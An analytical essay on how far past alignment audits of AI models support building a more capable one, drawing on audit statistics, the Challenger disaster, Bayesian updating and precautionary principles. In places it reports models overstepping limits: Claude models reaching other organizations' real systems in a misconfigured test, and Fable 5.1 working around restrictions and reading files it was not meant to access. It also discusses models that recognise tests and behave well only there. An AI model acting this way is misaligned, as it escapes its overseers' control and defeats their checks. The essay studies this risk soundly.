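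Anthropic also searched its own records and found four incidents, all in tests from one outside partner, in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's setup had mistakenly connected them to it. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this review found nothing else as severe. Such incidents therefore seem to be very rare, provided the search could detect them.

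In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though the model did better than Mythos 5 in the audit. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after these incidents, which outsiders had caught and its own tests had missed. In November, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk was still low for the next version.

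### What a clean record rules out

Interpolation is estimating within the range of existing data, and extrapolation is estimating beyond it. A baker who knows how long one-kilogram and two-kilogram loaves take to bake can interpolate the time for a loaf of one and a half kilograms. Estimating the time for a ten-kilogram loaf is extrapolation, and it depends much more on the baker understanding how heat moves through bread. Auditing an existing model again in familiar situations is mostly interpolation, while making predictions about a model that people might be unable to stop is extrapolation.

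Even within the tested range, a perfect record leaves some risk. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 tests with no failures, a tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, since a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because a treatment that harmed nobody in a small trial may still harm someone later.

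If a kind of misconduct never appeared in 4,100 independent audit sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.07%, which would still allow more than 700,000 cases in a billion conversations. The real bound would be somewhat higher, because many of Anthropic's scenarios appear twice and its sessions therefore aren't fully independent. Anthropic accepts that it can't feasibly run enough sessions to learn much about very rare behavior.

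The rule also requires future cases to resemble the tests. If 3,000 cars have crossed a bridge safely, the chance that the next similar car will bring it down is probably below 0.1%, but this is much less helpful for judging whether a train can cross. Tests can also overstate the risk in everyday use, since auditors deliberately choose tempting situations that may be unusual there. But an audit can't safely offer a model a real opportunity to take over, so the tests will always omit the most important case.

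People who point out that no model has caused a catastrophe are sometimes counting models instead of sessions. For four models, 3/n is a poor approximation, and the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. Even this bound is too low, because it assumes that all four models were able to cause one.

### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Rubber stiffens in the cold and seals less well. It was about 31°F at launch, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F.

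The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting for at least 53°F. NASA managers questioned their evidence. The discussion focused on earlier launches with O-ring damage, which showed no obvious pattern because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. It largely left out the launches without damage, which would have revealed the pattern. Of the 23 earlier launches with records, all four below 65°F had damaged O-rings in these joints, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones.

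The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalyzed the records in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve relating temperature to the probability of damage, and then estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced that to about 2%.

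The estimate for 31°F was an extrapolation, 22 degrees beyond the data. The statistician Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that other curves could fit the earlier launches about equally well and give quite different estimates at 31°F. So NASA could have seen good evidence in the records that cold was dangerous, but couldn't have determined from them how dangerous a launch at 31°F would be. The records also gave no grounds for assuming that it would be as safe as the earlier launches.

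The engineers also faced an unusual burden of proof. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued against launching, later testified that a contractor normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but that night he felt the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it wasn't. They couldn't prove this because nobody had flown at 31°F. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation to wait, and NASA launched. If the default had been to wait, the same lack of evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

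NASA had become used to O-ring damage because the shuttles kept returning safely. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded one ring only a third of the way through. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the design called for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers didn't understand. When a developer has caught and fixed a string of AI incidents, a reviewer could similarly ask whether it had predicted that sort of failure. If it had, the record suggests some understanding, but if each incident came as a surprise, the lack of serious harm may have been partly luck.

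The records available before the Challenger launch already suggested that cold was dangerous, whereas measured alignment has mostly improved with newer models. Challenger therefore doesn't show a favorable trend suddenly reversing. It supports the more limited conclusion that a reviewer should look at all the data, including the uneventful cases, and find out how far the proposed step lies outside them.

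### Putting the evidence into numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a set of good audit results should change someone's mind. The discontinuity claim is only about what *may* happen, so the calculation needs more definite hypotheses. In the running example, suppose that either the fifth model has a hidden fault that the earlier audits didn't reveal, or the trend continues and it has no such fault.

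Before looking at the audits, the hypothetical developer gives the hidden fault a 10% probability. If the trend claim is true, the developer thinks aud

results as good as the ones it got had a 90% probability. If there is a hidden fault, that probability is 60%, because whatever causes the fault might well have produced some bad results already.

Of 1,000 hypothetical developers in this position, 100 would later run into a hidden fault, and 60 of those would see good audits. Of the other 900, 810 would see good audits. So 870 developers would see good audits, and 60 of them, or about 7%, would later run into a hidden fault. If a hidden fault leads to catastrophe half the time, there would be 30 catastrophes among the 870 developers, a risk of about 3.4%.

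The good audits lowered the probability of a fault modestly, from 10% to 7%. The size of the drop depends on the ratio of 0.6, the probability of good audits if there is a fault, to 0.9, the probability if there isn't. If a faulty model could recognize every test and behave well in it, both probabilities might be 0.9. Then 90 of the 100 developers with a fault and 810 of the 900 without one would see good audits. The probability of a fault given good audits would be 90 out of 900, or 10%, the same as before the audits. The audits would provide no evidence about the fault, and the risk of catastrophe would be 5%.

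The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. All the figures are illustrations.

| Starting probability of a hidden fault | Chance of good audits with a fault | Chance of good audits without one | Probability of a fault after good audits | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% | 20% |

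In the third row, the developer has a much better test, which a model with a hidden fault would pass only a tenth of the time. Passing it reduces the estimated risk far more than passing the original audits did. In the last row, someone who starts at 50% still has good reason to be alarmed after seeing the same audits that lowered the developer's estimate to 7%. Much of the disagreement about the fifth model could therefore come from the starting probability, on which expert estimates vary widely.

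The developer might want to apply the same update for each of its four generations. If each audit were independent evidence with the same ratio, the probability of a fault would fall to about 2%. But if all four models could have passed for the same reason, such as a blind spot in the audit, the later results add little to the first.

### Why the trend still deserves weight

Measured alignment has improved over several generations of models, despite some setbacks. Each new model was beyond the tested range when its developer began to train it, so the trend could have failed at any of those steps, with measured alignment becoming sharply worse. If a developer ignored this evidence because the next model is also new, then by the same reasoning it could never learn anything from one model about another.

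The evidence also comes from audits, training records and monitoring of everyday use inside Anthropic, which have different weaknesses. Any of them could have shown serious hidden misalignment. In everyday use, Anthropic caught Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the cases it monitored, apparently to finish the user's task, and found no long-term strategic deception. Tools for reading internal activity are especially useful because they might expose a model that behaves well while planning something else. If they work, a faulty model is less likely to produce good results, which moves the developer toward the third row of the table.

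The failures also give some support to the trend claim. Most look like overeager attempts to complete a task or get a good score, and many were fairly easy to see once someone looked. In another outside test, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, but it didn't try to hide this. Training can plausibly correct faults of this kind, as OpenAI's results with Astra suggest. People have found only the visible faults, as a believer in hidden ones can point out, but that would be true of any record. If good behavior, bad behavior and improvement all fit the discontinuity claim, its supporters need an argument that doesn't rest on the record, such as a convincing account of why training would produce hidden aims.

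All this makes it reasonable to expect that a model somewhat more capable than the last, with similar training and uses, will be about as well aligned. The expectation is weaker for a large jump in capability, and weaker still if the new model will have opportunities that no earlier one had. Experience with earlier models is only one of four reasons that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives for thinking that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The others are how Anthropic trained the models, what it learned from deliberately training bad ones, and its alignment tests. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that a model's abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale. Outside checking has been fairly light so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)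 say that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

### What past false alarms show

People who think the danger is exaggerated often point out that earlier warnings did not come true. In 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it later that year without any evident disaster. Far more capable models have followed, along with more warnings.

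In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander argues against treating past false alarms as proof that the next warning is false too. If something dangerous will happen at an unknown point, sensible people will start warning about it before then. Their early warnings will seem wrong, and others may have stopped listening by the time the danger arrives. A doctor raising the dose of a new drug might worry at each step and find the patient well every time. That doesn't show that the patient can tolerate any dose, since every drug is toxic at a high enough dose. People could see the same series of false alarms whether or not there was a real danger ahead.

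The reply is that failed predictions should still lower trust in whoever made them, but how much depends on what they predicted. Suppose one forecaster gave each of four models a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another gave each a 2% chance. If the chances were independent, the first forecaster's estimates imply about a 6% chance that all four models would be safe, and the second's imply about a 92% chance. If all four turn out to be safe, people have good reason to trust the first forecaster much less, but hardly any reason to change their opinion of the second. A third person, who only warned about models capable of overpowering humanity, hasn't been tested yet and so can't claim credit for being right either.

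Losing trust in a forecaster does not make an argument wrong if other people can check it. In July 1985, Boisjoly sent his superiors a memo about the O-rings, warning that failure of a joint could kill a crew. He did not predict that the next flight would fail. He wrote that if a kind of damage already seen in one joint occurred in another, it would be "a jump ball" whether that joint held. The five safe shuttle flights between the memo and Challenger were consistent with this, though someone keeping score might have counted them as five false alarms. His superiors could have examined the damaged rings without having to trust his judgment.

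## Choosing a precautionary principle that gives an answer

After the audits, the invented developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at about 3.4%. Someone who began with more suspicion would estimate it at 20%, and nobody can prove which estimate is right. Precautionary principles are rules for deciding in this kind of position, but they differ widely. Some only forbid using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, while others require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe. Anyone who invokes "the precautionary principle" against the fifth model therefore needs to say which rule they mean and whether it gives the developer an answer.

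### Weak and strong versions

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, counts this among the weak versions and thinks no reasonable person could object to them. People buy smoke alarms, for example, without proof that their house will catch fire.

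If the developer applied the Rio wording to AI, it could no longer justify building the fifth model by saying that nobody has proved it dangerous. But the wording doesn't specify who has to prove what, or whether a year's delay would be cost-effective. The developer could build the model, wait or give up and still comply, so the wording doesn't determine which it should do.

Strong versions go further. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity should not go ahead when people don't fully understand its potential adverse effects. In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists issued the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions against threats of harm even when science hasn't fully established cause and effect. It adds that the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Unlike the Rio wording, the statement doesn't require the possible harm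 to be serious or irreversible.

The World Charter therefore sets a default and the Wingspread Statement assigns a burden, but neither specifies how strong the evidence must be. The hypothetical developer can't show that the fifth model is safe, so the Wingspread Statement does not allow it to build the model until more research supplies the proof. If nothing could supply that proof, the developer could never build the model.

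### Why strong versions can forbid everything

Sunstein objects that people reach this answer only because they look at one danger at a time. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing, if people apply it to all of them. He gives the example of a government that requires very long testing of new medicines, which protects some patients from bad drugs but leaves others to die waiting for good ones.

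Even the cost of a precaution can do harm. When Sunstein was writing, the US government had been considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have been allowing more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Some researchers estimate that every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to one death, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. On that estimate, the new limit could have caused almost 30 deaths a year. Other estimates are $15 million or $50 million per death, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of them. But a regulator who must avoid every plausible risk of death would have to reject both limits.

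The developer has the same problem. If it waits, patients may die whom the fifth model's medical research would have saved, and a less careful competitor may get ahead. Never building the model has the same drawbacks for longer. A strong version of the principle that covers every option therefore rules out proceeding, waiting and never building, so the developer can't use it to choose among them.

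The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, examines several attempts to escape this objection. One is to ignore any danger supported by less than some minimum of evidence. This removes far-fetched dangers, but the evidence that a precaution would cause harm can also meet the minimum, and then the rule again forbids both options. Another is to argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that a government acts when it passes a regulation, so it causes whatever harm the regulation does.

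His reply is weaker against a company that decides not to build something. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it can say that the developer would cause the deaths if its model killed people, but would only fail to prevent the deaths that a delayed model might have averted. They would need a different argument for a government ban.

### Two narrower rules

Sunstein later proposed two more limited principles, which *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) illustrates mainly with global warming. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about how large or how likely it is. They should then give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. If the hypothetical developer waits a year, it gives up whatever good the model would have done in that time. Under this principle, the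 developer should wait if it can expect to learn something useful and the loss isn't too great. That loss includes any deaths the model would have prevented that year, which are also irreversible.

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. These precautions are justified partly because people tend to give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss, and partly because they often can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. Sunstein adds that eliminating the worst case sometimes creates more serious problems than it solves. The principle rules out treating the fifth model as an ordinary product, but it doesn't determine whether the developer should wait or build the model with much heavier safeguards.

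### Testing a precaution against its own rule

Steel thinks proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk, answers Sunstein's objection. He finds the usual statements of this idea too vague, because even a modest precaution can do enough harm for the precautionary principle to forbid it. His more exact account requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that nobody may use a version of the principle to justify a precaution that the same version would forbid. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

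To apply the consistency test, the developer has to state its rule precisely, including how bad a harm must be and how much evidence there must be for it. Suppose its rule forbids any action that could lead to human extinction by a scientifically plausible route. If MIRI's account of misaligned superintelligence is plausible, this rule forbids building the fifth model now. Waiting a year may lead to many deaths, but it wouldn't ordinarily lead to extinction, so the rule allows it. If the developer had written "many deaths" instead of "human extinction", the rule would have forbidden waiting as well.

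The answer is therefore to wait, unless waiting also creates a plausible route to extinction. A critic could argue that it does, because a reckless competitor might build a similar model first. Never building the model is harder to justify under Steel's tests. It sacrifices more than a year's wait does, and it might fail the consistency test if advanced AI would help people survive some other threat, such as a terrible pandemic. The efficiency test might also favor a less burdensome precaution than a year's delay, such as training the model on isolated machines and stopping there, if the developer could be sure of still being able to delete it.

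Much depends on where the developer sets the level of harm. A good reason to set it at extinction is that people can recover from many terrible losses but not from extinction. The developer shouldn't set it there just to get the answer it wants.

### Gardiner's core principle

Another rule that gives an answer is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. If the developer builds the fifth model now, the worst outcome is catastrophe. The same is true if it waits, since it might build the model next year and fail then. If competitors pose no danger, never building the model has the least bad worst outcome, so maximin picks that option even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion.

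The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule and restricts it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and have other options that could turn out unacceptably badly. For example, a hiker with plenty of food who finds an unfamiliar mushroom doesn't know how likely it is to be poisonous, would gain only a slightly better dinner by eating it, and could die. The danger must also be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this requirement, although they agree on little else.

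If the fifth model meets all the conditions, the developer shouldn't build it. But if a year of research produced reliable probabilities, maximin would no longer apply and the developer could weigh costs and benefits in the usual way, so the answer is in effect to wait. If the fifth model fails any of the conditions, Gardiner's principle gives no answer.

The main parties to the AI debate don't use Gardiner's terms, but their positions conflict on whether his conditions are met. MIRI's leadership thinks extinction is very likely on the present course, while Anthropic rates the risk from its own current models as low. These estimates cover different situations, but anyone who trusts such an estimate for the fifth model doesn't need a rule for unreliable probabilities. An outsider who sees how much experts disagree could reasonably conclude that nobody has a reliable estimate.

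Extra caution may be justified even when the probabilities are reliable, however. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments (2023)* distinguishes an aversion to unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when people know how likely they are. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. For example, a developer that knew the risk of catastrophe was 5% might treat it as 10%. The developer would still consider the benefits, so whether it should proceed depends on how large they are and how much extra weight it gives to the catastrophe.

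Gardiner's condition about gains is probably the hardest to meet for AI. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal illness makes sense only if the gains are enormous. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, is far more worried about AI than that comparison might suggest, but in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle (2025)* she too lists substantial benefits that people hope for, including better public services, medical uses and help managing scarce resources. Someone might still accept the condition if they think present living standards are good enough and weaker models could provide most of these benefits.

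People also disagree about whether caution would guarantee an acceptable minimum. Steel summarizes Gardiner's principle as requiring that the precaution be certain to avert the catastrophe. A single developer can't ensure that by waiting if its competitors carry on, and the Windows on Theory blog expresses doubt that a general pause is feasible. Bostrom thinks even a successful pause wouldn't secure an acceptable minimum. Far fewer people dispute that extinction would be unacceptable. People who reject the third condition usually doubt that AI could realistically cause it.

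Steel's more general complaint is that Gardiner's principle adds little, because nearly every sensible decision rule favors a precaution that requires giving up almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. The principle also gives no guidance in harder cases. For example, some people base precaution on *minimax regret*, a rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available result. It gives the same answer as maximin about the mushroom. But someone who thought that missing the benefits of superintelligence would be a greater loss than a catastrophe today would build the fifth model under minimax regret but not under maximin. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* goes further and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle, and that nobody can rank such practices as weaker or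 stronger.

### Peterson's charge of incoherence

The decision theorist Martin Peterson has argued that precautionary principles, when stated precisely, are incoherent in the sense that they conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows the same conflict under weaker assumptions than Peterson's.

One principle Peterson considers is to prefer whichever option is less likely to lead to catastrophe, and to treat two options as equally good if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose the developer could train the fifth model in two ways, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of curing a disease and the second a 30% chance, and they are otherwise identical. The first is plainly better, but the principle treats them as equal. A defender of precaution can fix this fairly easily by applying the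 principle only to options with different chances of catastrophe. Stewart acknowledges that a defender might do this.

Peterson's other result is harder to avoid and concerns a more modest principle, that people should reject an option if it is substantially more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe and neither risk is negligible. That principle conflicts with the idea that a much better chance of a good outcome can sometimes justify a greater risk of a catastrophe. If going from a 1% risk to a 2% risk counts as a substantial increase, the principle doesn't allow the developer to accept it for any benefit, even the end of all cancer.

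Thomas Boyer-Kassem, another philosopher, replied that the values of a catastrophe and an ordinary benefit may not be comparable, in which case people can't trade one for the other. Steel replied that any answer to how much extra chance of an excellent result would exactly offset a given increase in the chance of catastrophe is arbitrary. Stewart shows that the conflict arises as long as someone may choose the substantially riskier option in at least one pair. It doesn't require exact offsetting or the ability to compare all outcomes.

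So a defender of the modest principle has to deny that any benefit could justify a substantially greater risk of catastrophe. That position is consistent, and some people may accept it when the catastrophe is extinction. They would conclude that the developer shouldn't build the fifth model as long as some other option is substantially safer. But they would also have to refuse similar trades everywhere else, which few people would be willing to do.

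Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. The developer would first drop any option that doesn't have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then use a precautionary rule to choose among the rest. Suppose reasonable estimates of the risk from the fifth model run from 3.4% to 20%. If building it now has the highest expected value at the low end and waiting has the highest at the high end, both options remain. If the precautionary rule is to prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, the developer should then wait. If building now had the highest expected value across the whole range, waiting would be dropped at the first step and the developer should proceed.

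The table compares the rules. The answers assume that the developer has the same inconclusive evidence as before.

| Rule | Must the developer prove safety? | Answer on the fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| Rio wording | No | None |
| Wingspread wording, for building only | Yes | Wait, or never if proof is impossible |
| Strong version, for every option | Yes, and so must anyone who wants to wait | None |
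| Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm | No | Wait, if the year is useful and not too costly |
| Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm | No | Wait, or build with special safeguards |
| Steel's tests, with extinction as the harm | No | Wait, unless waiting also risks extinction |
| Plain maximin | No | Never |
| Gardiner's core principle | No | Wait if his conditions hold, otherwise none |
| Stewart's two steps | No | Wait or proceed, depending on the range of estimates |

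Only the strong versions expressly make the developer prove its case, but several others shift the burden in practice. Critics first have to give some evidence of a serious and realistic threat, much as a defendant who claims self-defence in a murder trial has to give some evidence of it. Waiting then becomes the default, and the developer needs better evidence to justify going ahead. Critics of the fifth model can't point to an AI catastrophe that has already happened, so whether they have met that initial burden depends on how convincing their account of the danger is.

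### Asking how humanity would survive

Critics usually try to meet this initial burden by describing how AI could destroy humanity, and their opponents call the description speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. By survival they mean that, over the next few thousand years, people avoid extinction, near-extinction, and losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives.

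They describe four survival stories. In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would lead to it. With *alignment*, people build extremely powerful systems whose goals keep them from destroying humanity. With *oversight*, some of those systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

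Each story has difficulties. A technical plateau looks less likely as AI attracts more money and talent and as AI systems help to improve their successors. A ban would have to hold worldwide for a very long time, even though every country would have a reason to break it. Alignment is difficult because powerful systems might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight would have to become more reliable as systems became more powerful, and developers who achieved this would be tempted to trade some control for more capability.

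Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the previous ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of coming true gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the optimist's, so disagreements about the separate stories can produce a much larger disagreement about the chance of destruction.

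They think the difficulties make it unreasonable to assign 90% to each story, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. For example, to bring the total risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity would also need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed if the plateaus didn't.

The earlier calculation for the fifth model has the same form. Once the developer is ready to build a model that people might be unable to stop, it can no longer count on either plateau. The model's 5% risk before the audits is therefore a 10% chance that alignment fails multiplied by a 50% chance that oversight also fails. That calculation covers only one model, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider every system that people might build over thousands of years.

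Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has also estimated the risk from AI, objected that humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list, such as aligned AI systems holding misaligned ones in check. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for not coming. The friend could stay away for an unlisted reason, but probably won't. The comparison is a little generous, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has experience of living alongside superintelligence.

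Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. Vredenburgh counts this as an advantage because those people have to state their assumptions about institutions as well as technology. Asking how humanity will survive does put a tactical burden on anyone without a plausible answer, but asking how humanity would be destroyed just as easily puts a burden on the other side. If neither question has a complete answer, the choice between them doesn't determine whether the developer should build the fifth model.

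### One decision or many

Vredenburgh doubts that precaution would lead to a ban on dangerous AI. A precautionary rule usually applies only above some level of risk, and people have to decide whether to measure the risk of one decision or of many decisions together. Each slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk and promise real benefits, so the rule may favor building it when applied to that system alone, even though the same rule might forbid the whole series.

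Suppose the invented developer must stop whenever a decision carries more than a 1% risk of catastrophe. If it builds the fifth model in one jump, with a risk of 3.4%, it must stop. If it reaches the same capability through 35 small upgrades, each with an independent risk of 0.1%, the total risk is 1 − 0.999³⁵, which is also about 3.4%. But each upgrade is well below the 1% limit, so the developer never has to stop.

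Setting a limit on total risk doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can tell exactly when the next upgrade will exceed it. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider one decision at a time, as they have often done with climate change. Small accidents may not provide a warning either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually ran down their reserves, but one that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests to see how the whole financial system would cope with a shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

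Cappelen and colleagues largely agree with her about the politics. They add that a ban in Europe alone would do little if the United States and China carried on. But they argue that precaution, applied ideally, would require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes further development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI and turning back gets harder. A decision-maker should count that effect as part of the risk of this year's decision. If the risk keeps rising, it will eventually exceed any fixed limit, even if nobody can identify exactly when. They don't respond to Vredenburgh's remark about the burden of proof.

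Their argument makes it harder to defend assessing each upgrade alone, but it doesn't establish when the developer should stop. The developer could partly solve this by setting one risk limit for all the upgrades it plans before the next full review, and subtracting each upgrade's estimated risk from what remains. With a total limit of 1%, it would have to stop after about ten upgrades at 0.1% each, long before it reached the capability of the fifth model.

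## Setting how strong the evidence of safety must be

A developer could take a limit on the total risk, such as 1%, from a precautionary rule, or work one out from what it stands to gain and lose. If a catastrophe would be far worse than success would be good, the developer would need strong evidence of safety under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without a precautionary rule.

### The cost of being wrong

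No amount of testing makes a claim certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. He compared checking a drug for a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so the drug inspector should demand much more confidence. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

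Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas illustrates it with experiments on whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare exposed animals with unexposed ones and must decide how large a difference in cancer rates to count as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives, where a harmless chemical looks harmful, but more false negatives, where a harmful one looks harmless. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error only by running a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

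The people who audit AI models make similar choices. When the invented developer reports serious misconduct in 1% of tests, somebody has already decided which borderline cases to count. If the auditors left out cases they were unsure about, they may have missed real failures. A reviewer should therefore ask how they handled those cases, because the percentage doesn't show it.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, thought scientists should only estimate how probable a hypothesis is, not accept or reject it, partly because how much harm a mistake does depends on what people do with the hypothesis. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) points out that the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be good enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. Similarly, one set of audit results might justify running the fifth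 model on isolated machines but not releasing it.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. On his view, someone who reports a probability of 3.4% has accepted the claim that the probability is 3.4%, and so had to decide that the evidence for it was sufficient. Douglas adds that scientists make many such judgments before anyone else sees the results. So the people estimating the risk can't avoid value judgments entirely, but the developer can follow Jeffrey's advice in part by having one group estimate the risk and another decide how much risk to accept.

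High stakes don't make a catastrophe more probable. If the developer learned that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as it had thought, it should still estimate the probability at 3.4%, but it would have reason to require a lower probability before building. Hoping that the model will cure cancer doesn't make a catastrophe less probable either. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* quotes Douglas on this point: "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." If a critic responds to a good audit by describing how terrible extinction would be, that is a reason to want better evidence, but not to think the audit is wrong.

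### The break-even risk

Let B be the gain if the fifth model succeeds and L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both measured against never building it. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building the model has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. Never building it has a value of zero, since that is the baseline. Building is therefore better when

(1 − p)B > pL,

which rearranges to

p < B/(B + L).

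The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*, the probability of catastrophe at which building and never building have equal expected value.

Suppose the developer thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as success would be good. The break-even risk is then 1/101, or about 1%, so the 3.4% risk that it estimated after the good audits is too high. If it thinks a catastrophe would be only 10 times as bad, the break-even risk is 1/11, or about 9%, and it should prefer building to never building. The model and the audits are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because the developer judges the catastrophe differently.

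The table, again an illustration, shows which of the two options is better for the developer and for the more suspicious person, who estimates the risk at 20%.

| Size of the loss | Break-even risk | If the risk is 3.4% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | Build | Build |
| 10 times the gain | 9.1% | Build | Never build |
| 100 times the gain | 1% | Never build | Never build |
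| 1,000 times the gain | 0.1% | Never build | Never build |

At a risk of 3.4%, building the model is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 28 times the gain. At 20%, the loss must be less than four times the gain. Two people can therefore agree about the risk but disagree about whether to build the model. They can also both refuse to build it even though they disagree about the risk. Before arguing about the audits again, they should find out whether they disagree about the risk or about how large the loss is relative to the gain.

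People can reasonably choose very different values for L and B. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, could choose a fairly low ratio, as Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery suggests. The ratio could be enormous for someone who also counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. The values should also cover everyone the decision affects, because a company that counted only its own profits and losses would treat human extinction as little worse than bankruptcy.

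Courts can use the same arithmetic to derive a standard of proof solely from how bad a wrongful conviction is relative to a wrongful acquittal. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

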